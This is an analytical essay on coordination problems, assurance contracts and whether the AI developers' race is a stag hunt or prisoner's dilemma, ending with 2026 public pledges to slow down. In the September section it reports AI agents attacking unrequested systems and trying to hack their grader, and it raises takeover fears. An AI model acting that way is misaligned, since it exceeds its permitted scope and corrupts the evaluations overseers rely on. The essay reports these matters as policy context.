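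Fundraisers rely on visible first moves. Benjamin Franklin advised asking people who were sure to give first, then showing the list of donors to people who might not. *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* reports a field experiment with 3,000 households in which contributions to a university campaign rose nearly sixfold when the money already in hand went from 10 to 67 per cent of the goal. Donors may have felt safer joining others, but they may also have taken the early money as a sign that the project was a good one.

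Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, tracked pledges second by second. Groups of ten students had two minutes to pledge 300 experimental dollars to a project, and everyone could see the pledges as they came in. Projects that reached the target had raised an average of 209 by halfway, compared with 129 for those that failed. After a slow start, students were less likely to pledge anything in the second minute.

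### Starting small

Small groups coordinate more easily, so one remedy is to start with a small group and add people. Weber (2006) tried this in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, using Van Huyck and colleagues' lowest-effort game. In earlier experiments with such games, 86 per cent of pairs had reached the highest effort by the fifth round, compared with only 18 per cent of groups of three and no group of six or more.

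Weber first ran five groups that had twelve members from the start, and in all five the lowest effort fell to 1. Twelve other sessions started with two students, and the rest joined later, nearly always one at a time, on a schedule everyone had seen. In nine of these sessions, newcomers had watched the group's results. Five of those nine groups kept their lowest effort at 3 or above for at least two rounds after reaching twelve members, and three of the five kept it at the maximum of 7. In the other three sessions, newcomers had not seen the results, and the lowest effort had fallen to 1 by the time the group had eight members.

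The successful groups still relied on common knowledge, since everyone knew that the newcomers had seen the record. But a record of high effort gives people a reason to expect high effort to continue, which an announcement of the rules does not.

Growth fails when it is too fast, and the right pace is easy to misjudge. In a related experiment, Weber let one participant in each session decide when to add members. All four added members too quickly at first, and effort dropped. Two then started again more slowly and ended with twelve members and a lowest effort of 6 or 7. In another session, members came to expect effort to fall by one step whenever someone joined, and some lowered theirs in advance. The evidence that growth works is only suggestive, because newcomers knew the record in just nine sessions.

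*Efficient Large‐Size Coordination Via Voluntary Group Formation* describes a later experiment in which players could leave groups or merge them, and larger groups offered larger gains. Most communities ended up with large groups that coordinated well. These groups had grown from small ones whose members all made the maximum effort and did not panic when effort occasionally dipped.

Slow growth cannot move a large group out of a worse outcome it is already stuck in, unless the group breaks up and starts again. Slow growth also requires that a small group gain something by itself. Telephones meet this condition because two people who have them can call each other. A standard that needs sixty users does not, because the first two people to adopt it get nothing until fifty-eight more join.

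### Pledges that bind only if enough people sign

An assurance contract is designed to move a group to the better outcome. People sign a pledge that binds them only if enough others sign too. An AI company's promise to slow down if its rivals do has the same form.

Suppose a hundred firms are considering a new standard. Each firm that switches gains $100 if at least sixty switch and loses $200 if fewer do. A firm that doesn't switch gains and loses nothing. Without a contract, a firm should switch only if it is more than two-thirds sure that at least fifty-nine others will. Suppose an organiser then collects pledges to switch that take effect only if at least sixty firms sign. A firm that signs risks only the time it takes, worth, say, $1, so signing is worthwhile if the firm thinks the chance that at least fifty-nine others will sign is more than one in a hundred.

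That is a great improvement, but it doesn't remove the bad equilibrium. A firm that is sure the contract will fail saves a dollar by not signing. If all hundred firms are sure of this, none of them sign, and the contract fails as they expected.

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, proposed that the organiser pay everyone who signed if too few people sign. In this case $5 each would be enough:

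| Firm's choice | Fewer than 59 others sign | At least 59 others sign |
|---|---|---|
| **Sign an ordinary contract** | −$1 | $99 |
| **Sign a contract with a $5 bonus** | $4 | $99 |
| **Don't sign** | $0 | $0 |

With the bonus, signing is better in both columns, so all hundred firms sign and the organiser never has to pay. Tabarrok compares this to deposit insurance, where a promise to repay depositors in full prevents the run that would make repayment necessary. Each firm can decide without guessing what the others will do, but it must trust the organiser to pay if fewer than sixty sign, which could cost the organiser as much as $295.

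Signing is best for every firm here because a firm that stays out gets nothing. Suppose instead that the pledges fund a shared laboratory worth $100 to each of the hundred firms, whether or not it signs, and that each signer pays $50. The bonus still rules out the outcome in which nobody signs, but in equilibrium exactly sixty firms sign, and every firm would rather be one of the forty that don't. The organiser could make signing best for everyone again by requiring all hundred signatures, but then a single absent or stubborn firm could stop the project.

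Organisers also seldom know how much people value the result. In Tabarrok's model, if production costs are negligible and valuations are spread evenly from zero to some maximum, the most profitable contract for a large group succeeds only about half the time. But if the valuations of a hundred people are bunched closely around the average, it succeeds more than 99 per cent of the time. *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* treats the less favourable case as typical and concludes that such contracts could rarely raise much money.

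Cason and colleagues tested bonuses in their two-minute campaigns, where every project was worth more to the group than it cost. With ordinary refunds, groups funded 43.5 per cent of projects. A bonus of 20 per cent of each pledge, payable if the project failed, raised this to 60.5 per cent, but many students waited until the last few seconds to pledge, and some groups then fell just short. When only pledges in the first minute earned the bonus, groups funded 67 per cent, though the difference between the two bonuses could have been chance. Even then, a third of worthwhile projects failed, and a real organiser would have had to pay bonuses that in theory never fall due.

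A bonus may also help by signalling a project's quality to investors. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas argue in *Signaling Quality* (2024) that organisers with weak projects are less willing to offer a bonus because they are more likely to have to pay it.

### The National Popular Vote compact

American states have been using an assurance contract to try to change how the country elects its president. Each state has a number of electoral votes, and a candidate needs 270 of the 538 to win. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, member states will give their electoral votes to whoever wins the most votes nationwide, but only once the members together have 270. A state that did this alone might give its electoral votes to a candidate its own voters had rejected, while the other states awarded theirs as before.

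Virginia joined in April 2026 (Lopez, 2026, *Virginia joins a national effort*). On 4 December 2026 the members were eighteen states and the District of Columbia, with 222 electoral votes (Kaback, 2026, *Is this the end of the Electoral College?*). They need another 48.

The compact governs an election only if its members have a majority of electoral votes on 20 July of that year. States may leave, but a withdrawal in the last six months of a president's term doesn't take effect until the next president has been chosen. Terms end on 20 January, so a member state cannot pull out of that election after 20 July if the campaign turns against its preferred candidate.

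National Popular Vote (2026), the organisation campaigning for the compact, sees a way for it to reach 270 electoral votes during 2027. In the November midterms, Democrats won full control of the state governments of Pennsylvania, Michigan, Wisconsin, Nevada and Arizona, which together have 61 electoral votes. If the 48 votes still needed have to come from these five states, Pennsylvania and Michigan must both join, along with at least two of the others.

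Until the member states have 270 electoral votes, a state can join without changing how it appoints its electors. The states that complete the total know that their signatures will have an immediate effect, and these five have something to lose. Raw Story's *Electoral College kill switch within reach for Dems after midterm landslide* (2026) points out that some of the Democrats' biggest winners would be making their own states less powerful. Fund (2026) notes in *Democrats’ Midterm Gains Could Trigger National Popular Vote Compact Before 2028* that critics also expect constitutional challenges. The contract protects a state from acting alone, but it gives a state that prefers the present system no reason to join.

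### Fines, insurance and delegation

Payments and penalties can also reduce the confidence that people need. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 0 and 3, someone could fine hunters who go after hares, compensate hunters whose partners desert them, or do both:

| Change to the stag hunt | How sure a hunter must be of the other |
|---|---|
| **None** | More than 75% |
| **Fine of 1 for hunting hare** | More than 50% |
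| **Deserted stag hunter receives 2.5** | More than 33% |
| **Both** | Not at all |

With both changes, a deserted stag hunter gets 2.5 and a hare hunter gets 2, so hunting stag is better whatever the other hunter does. Neither change alone would have been enough.

If everyone responds by hunting stag, nobody pays the fine or claims the compensation. But someone has to check who hunted what. Otherwise a hunter could sleep all day and then claim that his partner had deserted him. If there turns out to be no stag, hunters will have given up hares they could have caught in order to avoid the fine.

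Chwe objected to fines because people want to help punish others only if enough of their neighbours will too. Exclusion can avoid this problem, because each person can stop dealing with a shirker without waiting for anyone else. Arno Riedl, Ingrid Rohde and Martin Strobel let players in a lowest-effort game choose whom to keep in their networks. According to a Tinbergen Institute summary, the threat of exclusion was a powerful way to get maximum effort, even in groups of 24. The threat works only if members have something to lose by being left out and others can see who shirked.

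A group can also let a trusted body decide for everyone. This is especially useful when members disagree about the goal, like the two firms that each preferred a different standard, because the body can pick one. If it can enforce its decision, members need to know only the order and the penalty. Otherwise, its order is just another public announcement, and each member must still expect the others to obey. Members usually have to agree to set up such a body first, and a bad choice hurts them all. Weber's managers, who alone controlled how fast their groups grew, all made the same mistake at first.

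### How much common knowledge each method saves

| Method | What people still need to believe about the others | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Focal point** | They face the same choice and find the same answer obvious | A shared background, built up beforehand |
| **Visible first move** | The first mover must expect enough others to see and follow | Risk to the first mover |
| **Slow growth** | They know the group's record and will live up to it | Time |
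| **Ordinary assurance contract** | There is some chance that enough will sign | Someone to count and enforce the pledges |
| **Contract with a bonus, if outsiders gain nothing** | Nothing | A sponsor who can pay if it fails |
| **Large enough fine or insurance** | Nothing | Monitoring, and payments if people still hold back |
| **Trusted body with power to enforce** | Nothing, once it exists | Members' control over the decision |

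The difference is clearer if each of the hundred firms hears of a scheme in a private letter and does not know whether the others got one. A firm that trusts the sponsor should still sign the contract with the $5 bonus. It might sign the ordinary contract if it thinks there is even a small chance that fifty-nine others got the same letter and will act on it. But a letter praising the group's record of cooperation would do little good, because the firm would not know whether anyone else had read it.

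## Is the race between AI developers a coordination problem?

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models. If one delays a release to run more safety tests, it may lose customers, investors and researchers to rivals that don't delay. Each rival faces the same risk, so each has reason to hurry even if it would prefer that everyone slowed down. These race dynamics, in which developers go faster or take less care because their rivals might, also exist between countries, above all the United States and China.

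Commentators often call the race between AI developers a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the term because AI might be safer if everyone slowed down together, but a laboratory or country that slowed down alone would risk losing. Connor Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to see a kind of prisoner's dilemma, since neither wanted to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage.

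Both descriptions fit a stag hunt just as well, because a hunter who waits for the deer alone also does badly. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would race even if it were certain that the others had slowed down. If the companies would slow down given that certainty, they have a coordination problem.

### What a lone racer gains

Suppose two developers each choose whether to race or hold back. Each gets 10 if both hold back and 4 if both race. A developer that holds back alone gets 1, and one that races alone gets *w*.

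| Race game | Other holds back | Other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10, 10 | 1, *w* |
| **Race** | *w*, 1 | 4, 4 |

If *w* is 12, each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *w* is 7, each does best by matching the other, so the game is a stag hunt. In the stag hunt, a developer that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* expects 10*p* + (1 − *p*) from holding back and 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*) from racing, so holding back is better if *p* is above 1/2.

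The value of *w* depends partly on how dangerous it is to race. Suppose a lone racer gets 12 if all goes well and 0 if the race ends in catastrophe, which has probability *r*. Its average payoff is then 12(1 − *r*), which falls below 10 once *r* is above 1/6. With the other payoffs fixed, a developer should then hold back if *p* is above 3/(1 + 12*r*):

| Chance of catastrophe | Payoff from racing alone | Type of game | How sure a developer must be that its rival will hold back |
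|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 12 | Prisoner's dilemma | Even certainty is not enough |
| **1/10** | 10.8 | Prisoner's dilemma | Even certainty is not enough |
| **1/4** | 9 | Stag hunt | More than 75% |
| **5/12** | 7 | Stag hunt | More than 50% |
| **2/3** | 4 | Stag hunt | More than 33% |

With the other payoffs fixed, a rival's catastrophe does not harm a developer that holds back. An early model, *To regulate or not* (2019), likewise assumed that the risk fell only on developers who skipped precautions. But a catastrophe might hit everyone, and two racers could also cause one. To allow for this, we can multiply all the payoffs that involve racing by 1 − *r*. The game still changes type at 1/6, because that depends only on what a developer gains by racing against a rival that holds back. But as *r* rises, the confidence a developer needs that its rival will hold back falls faster. When *r*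 is 1/2, it is 27 per cent instead of 43, because a developer gives up less by holding back alone if the rival's race will probably ruin both of them.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher's post on the forum LessWrong, gives a general formula for when the race is a stag hunt. *W* is how much better it is to win the race than to live in a world where nobody builds superintelligence, and *D* is how much worse a catastrophe is than that world. The race is a stag hunt if the chance of catastrophe is above *W*/(*W* + *D*). In the example above, *W* is 2 and *D* is 10, so the threshold is 1/6. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent, and if it is ninety-nine times as bad, 1 per cent. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because a developer can lose only to a rival that races.

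The post concludes that, by their own estimates, the heads of most Western laboratories should find an agreement feasible. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI, for instance, have both put the risk of an AI takeover at 10 per cent or more. But a developer's decision depends on the risk *r* that it assigns to its own race, which may be much lower if it trusts its own precautions and thinks the danger comes mainly from other people's races. Leaders may also value winning more than the post assumes. One reader replied that, for an individual, building superintelligence quickly could mean living more or less forever instead of dying of old age.

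### The same calculation for countries

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) applies similar reasoning to two countries, one of which will develop artificial general intelligence (AI that can replace people in most tasks of economic or military importance). The country that gets there first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the added risk of catastrophe. A country that does not accelerate has a chance *x*, below one-half, of beating a rival that does.

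A country therefore gains (1/2 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) on average by accelerating, before the shared cost. If that gain is larger than *c*, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they face a coordination problem called a stag hunt, despite the report's title. For example, if *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 1/4, the gain is 20. The race is then a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is 10 and a stag hunt if *c* is 30.

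These payoffs also determine how much each country needs to trust its rival. A country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than the gain from accelerating divided by the shared cost. That threshold is 20/30, or two-thirds, when *c* is 30, and 20/200, or 10 per cent, when *c* is 200. Holding back avoids the shared cost only if the rival holds back too, but when that cost is large, even a small chance of avoiding it is worth giving up the gain from accelerating.

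Repeated choices can help, as they did for Skyrms's Trigger players, who each cooperated until the other defected. But Abraham and colleagues point out that the arrival of general AI ends the game. A country that cheats and wins has no later rounds to fear, so the threat of retaliation is weak if both sides think the technology may be close. When general AI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, cooperation can last if the countries gain more in the meantime from mutual restraint than from mutual acceleration.

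The model leaves open which game the United States and China are in, because nobody has measured *A*, *B* or *c*. It also assumes that the two countries have identical payoffs and agree about the risks. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the most growth. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a first strike makes matters worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds a risk of catastrophe that builds up over time.

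### When developers disagree about the risk

In the race game, suppose one developer puts *r* at 1/4 and the other puts it at 1/10. The first sees a stag hunt and would hold back if the other did, but the second sees a prisoner's dilemma and will race whatever the first does. If the first knows this, it races too, because it prefers a payoff of 4 to a payoff of 1. An outsider who watched both race could not tell that one of them would have held back if the other had.

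A developer may race merely because it suspects that its rival is this unworried. With *r* at 1/4, it should hold back only if it is more than 75 per cent sure that its rival will too. If it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the rival puts *r* below 1/6, it can be at most 70 per cent sure, so it should race even if it is certain that any rival as worried as itself would hold back. If the rival is just as worried and has the same doubt, both race because each suspects the other of an opinion that neither holds, like the Saudi men who misjudged their neighbours' views.

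Even slight differences can have this effect. Suppose each developer estimates *r* with a small private error and knows nothing else about it. As in the investment game between two firms, developers with low estimates race, which gives those with slightly higher estimates reason to race too. This continues until estimates reach 5/12, where even odds that the rival will hold back are enough to justify holding back. If *r* is 1/3, both developers race, although each is sure that the risk is well above 1/6. Above 5/12 they may hold back, but this isn't guaranteed, because in this game racing is always the best reply to a rival that races.

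A risk assessment that both developers trusted and knew the other trusted could make *r* common knowledge. If the estimate were 1/3, mutual restraint would become an equilibrium again, though each developer would still have to be more than 60 per cent sure that the other would hold back. An estimate of 1/10 would make it common knowledge that both had reason to race.

### Whether it helps to know how far rivals have got

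Common knowledge of capabilities can be harmful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winning team's AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

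Capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum *m*. A high *m* means that skill matters more than cutting corners. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, *e* = 1, *m* = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 1, *m* = 2** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
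| **Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *m* = 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When capabilities are public, a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. When nobody knows who is ahead, a team can weigh only the average benefit of cutting precautions, and with two teams that benefit is too small to justify the risk. The last row of the table shows an exception, where a weak team that knows only its own capability takes large risks even when its rival is much weaker. With public information, the team could see that it could be more careful and still stay ahead. This can make public information safer than private information when enmity is low and skill matters little.

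In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety levels once, so they can use what they learn about a rival only to decide how much risk to take, not to reward its restraint or respond when it speeds up. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can also prevent the trust that teams need to make agreements. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager later studied how uncertainty about rivals' capabilities affects investment in safety, in a 2024 article on international technology races. Abraham and colleagues cite the article as work on how changes in who knows what can promote cooperation.

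Knowing a rival's progress is more useful when developers can react to it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. As long as the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of what safety research can handle, a disaster could end both firms' profits. The firms can race at full speed or match the pace of safety research.

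The size of the danger determines which of these patterns is an equilibrium. If the danger is low, firms race, and there is no equilibrium of the standard kind in which they pace forever. At intermediate levels, both racing and pacing are equilibria, so the firms have a coordination problem. If the danger is high enough, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept going. The model differs from the race game above in this respect. The danger depends only on the more advanced firm, so the leader can reduce it alone for as long as it stays ahead.

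One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples falls in the intermediate range. If two firms start level, each is 16 per cent better off when both pace themselves than when both race. But if one firm has a small lead and its rival will race regardless, the leader loses about 1.5 per cent by slowing down until the rival catches up. A firm that expects its rival to race will therefore race too, although both would gain by slowing down together.

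Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide new models for a fixed time before releasing them. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival notices, which makes cheating more tempting. For some levels of danger, pacing can last only if the delay is short enough.

A rule that made developers disclose their progress could therefore deter cheating on an agreement to go slower. Without such an agreement, though, it might encourage two developers to take more risks by showing them that they were almost level.

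### The case that each developer gains by racing

In Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three laboratories each decide how much computing power to use to make AI more capable. A laboratory that finishes sooner gets its rewards earlier and is more likely to win the commercial prize, but it bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. Even if all three adopted the pace that is best for them jointly, each would gain by speeding up, so assurance that the others will keep to that pace is not enough.

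In the main version, racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human scientists in every field. A common rule would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 4 per cent. If only one laboratory adopts the common pace, its rivals slow down, but not to that pace. Statements of good intent would not hold laboratories to the slower pace, so Gan expects that a September 2026 safety accord that sets no limit on speed will leave the race as fast as before.

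Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would spend half of their computing power on capability research. The results therefore show how strong the contest would have to be to produce such a race, not how strong the real contest is. The model also suggests a remedy that changes the laboratories' payoffs. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger of its own research, so all would slow to the common pace. In practice, releases come late, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what the others publish.

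Askell, Brundage and Hadfield also looked for ways to change the payoffs, in a less formal 2019 paper. They argued that responsible AI development poses a collective action problem for companies, and named five things that make cooperation more likely, given here with their counterparts in the race game: trust that others will cooperate (*p*), a large shared benefit if they do (raising the 10), a small loss from cooperating alone (raising the 1), a small gain from exploiting others (lowering *w*), and a large shared loss if nobody cooperates (lowering the 4).

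### Those who think restraint is rational

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race between states to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and will race only if it thinks the others will. To benefit from winning, a state would have to avoid a war with its rivals, keep control of the AI and prevent the few people in charge of it from taking over the state. Racing makes each of these harder. If Katzke and Futerman are right, *w* is low even for a state that is sure to finish first.

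Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma but reject its payoffs, arguing that people may overestimate what a winner would gain and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Katja Grace, who has long disputed the comparison with an arms race, argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish developer.

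Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both the United States and China. They add in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that independent auditors could check whether developers were keeping to the limits. The two claims depend on each other because, in a stag hunt, restraint is rational only for a side that expects the other to hold back. Wagman (2026) states this condition directly in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* and proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would not require the two countries to trust each other.

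Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, also describe US-Chinese competition as a stag hunt, but for a less convincing reason. They point out that one country's use of an AI model does not stop another from using it, so both can benefit. That makes cooperation valuable, as it is in a prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't show that a country whose rival held back would also hold back rather than try to get far ahead.

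### Those who would keep racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that an arms-control treaty on AI would be extremely unstable. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes his argument that a country could too easily break out of the agreement and reach superintelligence first, and that being months behind might mean being behind permanently. The post also quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons to deter an attack and never fire them, but if building superintelligence is the same as using it, the loser has no chance to retaliate.

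These arguments mainly concern what happens to a country that holds back alone. If that country's payoff in the race game with *w* at 7 falls from 1 to −20, the game is still a stag hunt, but a country now has to be 89 per cent sure that its rival will hold back, up from 50 per cent. A treaty would need very good inspections to give that much confidence. If inspectors cannot detect a secret project in time, both sides may race although each would prefer that both stop. Aschenbrenner and Ash may therefore be right that an agreement would fail, even if they are wrong that each country would break an agreement it could trust.

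The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. Because they share the danger but only the winner gets the prize, it is supposedly rational to ignore the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) develops the idea in a model with two identical players who cannot speed up safety research. Ignoring the danger makes sense for a country whose rival is certain to race, since it faces the danger anyway. If the rival holds back, a country that races creates the danger itself, so it is better off racing only if the prize is large enough to make up for that.

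Some think the prize is that large. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, stress how much AI could add to a state's power. Others think fast progress benefits everyone. If each developer in the race game got 11 when both raced and 10 when both held back, with *w* at 12, each would do better by racing whatever the other did, and both would prefer racing to mutual restraint. Game theorists call this a deadlock, and it leaves no problem to solve. Fudenberg and Koh also mention critics who fear that a government-imposed slowdown would mainly protect the leading companies.

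A game can look like a deadlock in each round and still end badly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which two players who both develop AI unsafely earn 2 each per round, and two who both develop it safely earn 1 each. Unsafe development pays more in every round, but it adds to a player's risk of losing everything. Over a whole race, two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. If the risk of disaster over the race is above about 13 per cent, both would do better to be safe throughout. Players chose unsafe development more often when they fell behind.

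Some writers doubt that there is a race to win. An essay in Lawfare argues that the race to the Moon had a clear finish and AI development does not. If so, a short delay would hurt a country less than talk of a race implies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence, and warns that this could provoke Beijing into racing. In a stag hunt, a country that wrongly believes its rival is racing can start to race itself, which gives the rival a reason to do the same.

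Even governments that agree to slow down may disagree about how. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. A freeze would preserve an American lead, while a deal that let China catch up first would remove it. Both countries might prefer either deal to racing and still each hold out for the one it likes better, as the two firms with rival standards did.

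American companies face a further difficulty, because each must consider both its American competitors and Chinese developers. Suppose they would all gladly slow down if no one but their American competitors had to do the same. They may still race if they expect Chinese developers to overtake them, and better assurances from their American competitors would not change that.

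## What have AI developers said publicly about slowing down, and what has followed?

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the heads of two rival developers said on stage that they would welcome more time. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that a somewhat slower pace would be good for society but would take coordination. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. If the United States stopped selling them advanced chips, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work something out.

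In June, Anthropic's research institute published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can design and build its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) sets out the conditions. Several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who judges.

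The offer resembles an unfinished assurance contract. It doesn't specify a number of companies or a date, and nobody is collecting signatures. Anthropic also wrote that it expected to slow down, which is weaker than a promise.

An earlier appeal came in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked all laboratories to pause their training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no laboratory paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident the others would follow. Amodei (2026) instead argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense then, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from such weak models. If other leaders agreed, they would not have paused even with better assurances about their rivals.

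In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, and wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that going slower would help but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

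A published list of names suits Schulman's purpose well. An employee who had worried privately could see how many colleagues had signed on to the same worry, and she knew they could see her name too. But the signatories asked only for the option to slow down, so someone who wanted to continue at full speed for another year could have signed without contradiction.

### Nine hours in September

On 12 September, after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning about the technology, Amodei published his essay, which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the grader evaluating them. Amodei feared that within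 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once. Three rivals endorsed the essay the same day, in the sequence that Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives:

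| Time (US Eastern) | Who | What he said |
|---|---|---|
| **10 a.m.** | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Developers need to pace the frontier |
| **11 a.m.** | Elon Musk, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | "Dario is right" |
| **12.30 p.m.** | Sam Altman, OpenAI | He agrees "that we need to pace the frontier" |
| **7 p.m.** | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction is correct, but "the details need working through" |

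The three replies were public and referred to the same text. But none included a number or a date, and Berkowitz cautioned that the companies had not yet shown that they agreed on what "slow" meant.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic that night to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the plan was either a bid for rules that would suit them or an election stunt. The political scientist Dave Karpf, from the opposite side, had a related suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he welcomed the argument that commercial racing is dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

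Both had a point, because endorsing the essay required little of the companies. A leader may gain from a rule that holds everyone to the same speed, since the rule preserves its lead. A company that is behind gains if it keeps going while the leader slows down. Either could therefore praise the essay without intending to give anything up.

### The White House accord

Seventeen days later, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

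1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and afterwards.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. The accord imposes no legal duties and does not limit how fast they develop AI, so Gan did not expect it to change their pace.

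Supporters of the accord disagreed about what it had settled. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks treated the matter as finished and wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Everyone in the room had heard the same words, but a company that signed could not tell from those words whether the others now felt bound to do anything new.

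On the same day, OpenAI presented products that make AI more persistent and independent. Altman had said OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", although it was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

### Whether anyone slowed down

The best outside evidence on a developer's pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic invited METR's researchers to examine internal data and interview staff. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The researchers believed that much of the increase came from the help of AI.

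The estimate is poor evidence that Anthropic broke its word. The data covered about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, so roughly the first four weeks came before Amodei's essay. Work started in the spring can also improve a company's autumn models, whatever its leaders have decided since. And Anthropic had promised in September to admit evaluators, but had not committed to any particular speed. The estimate does show that Anthropic, which had called for a slowdown, was still moving much faster than it had the year before, despite two months of public agreement.

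Its rivals also kept producing new models. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #195* that by 19 November Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and Google had new models called Hydrogen and Neon.

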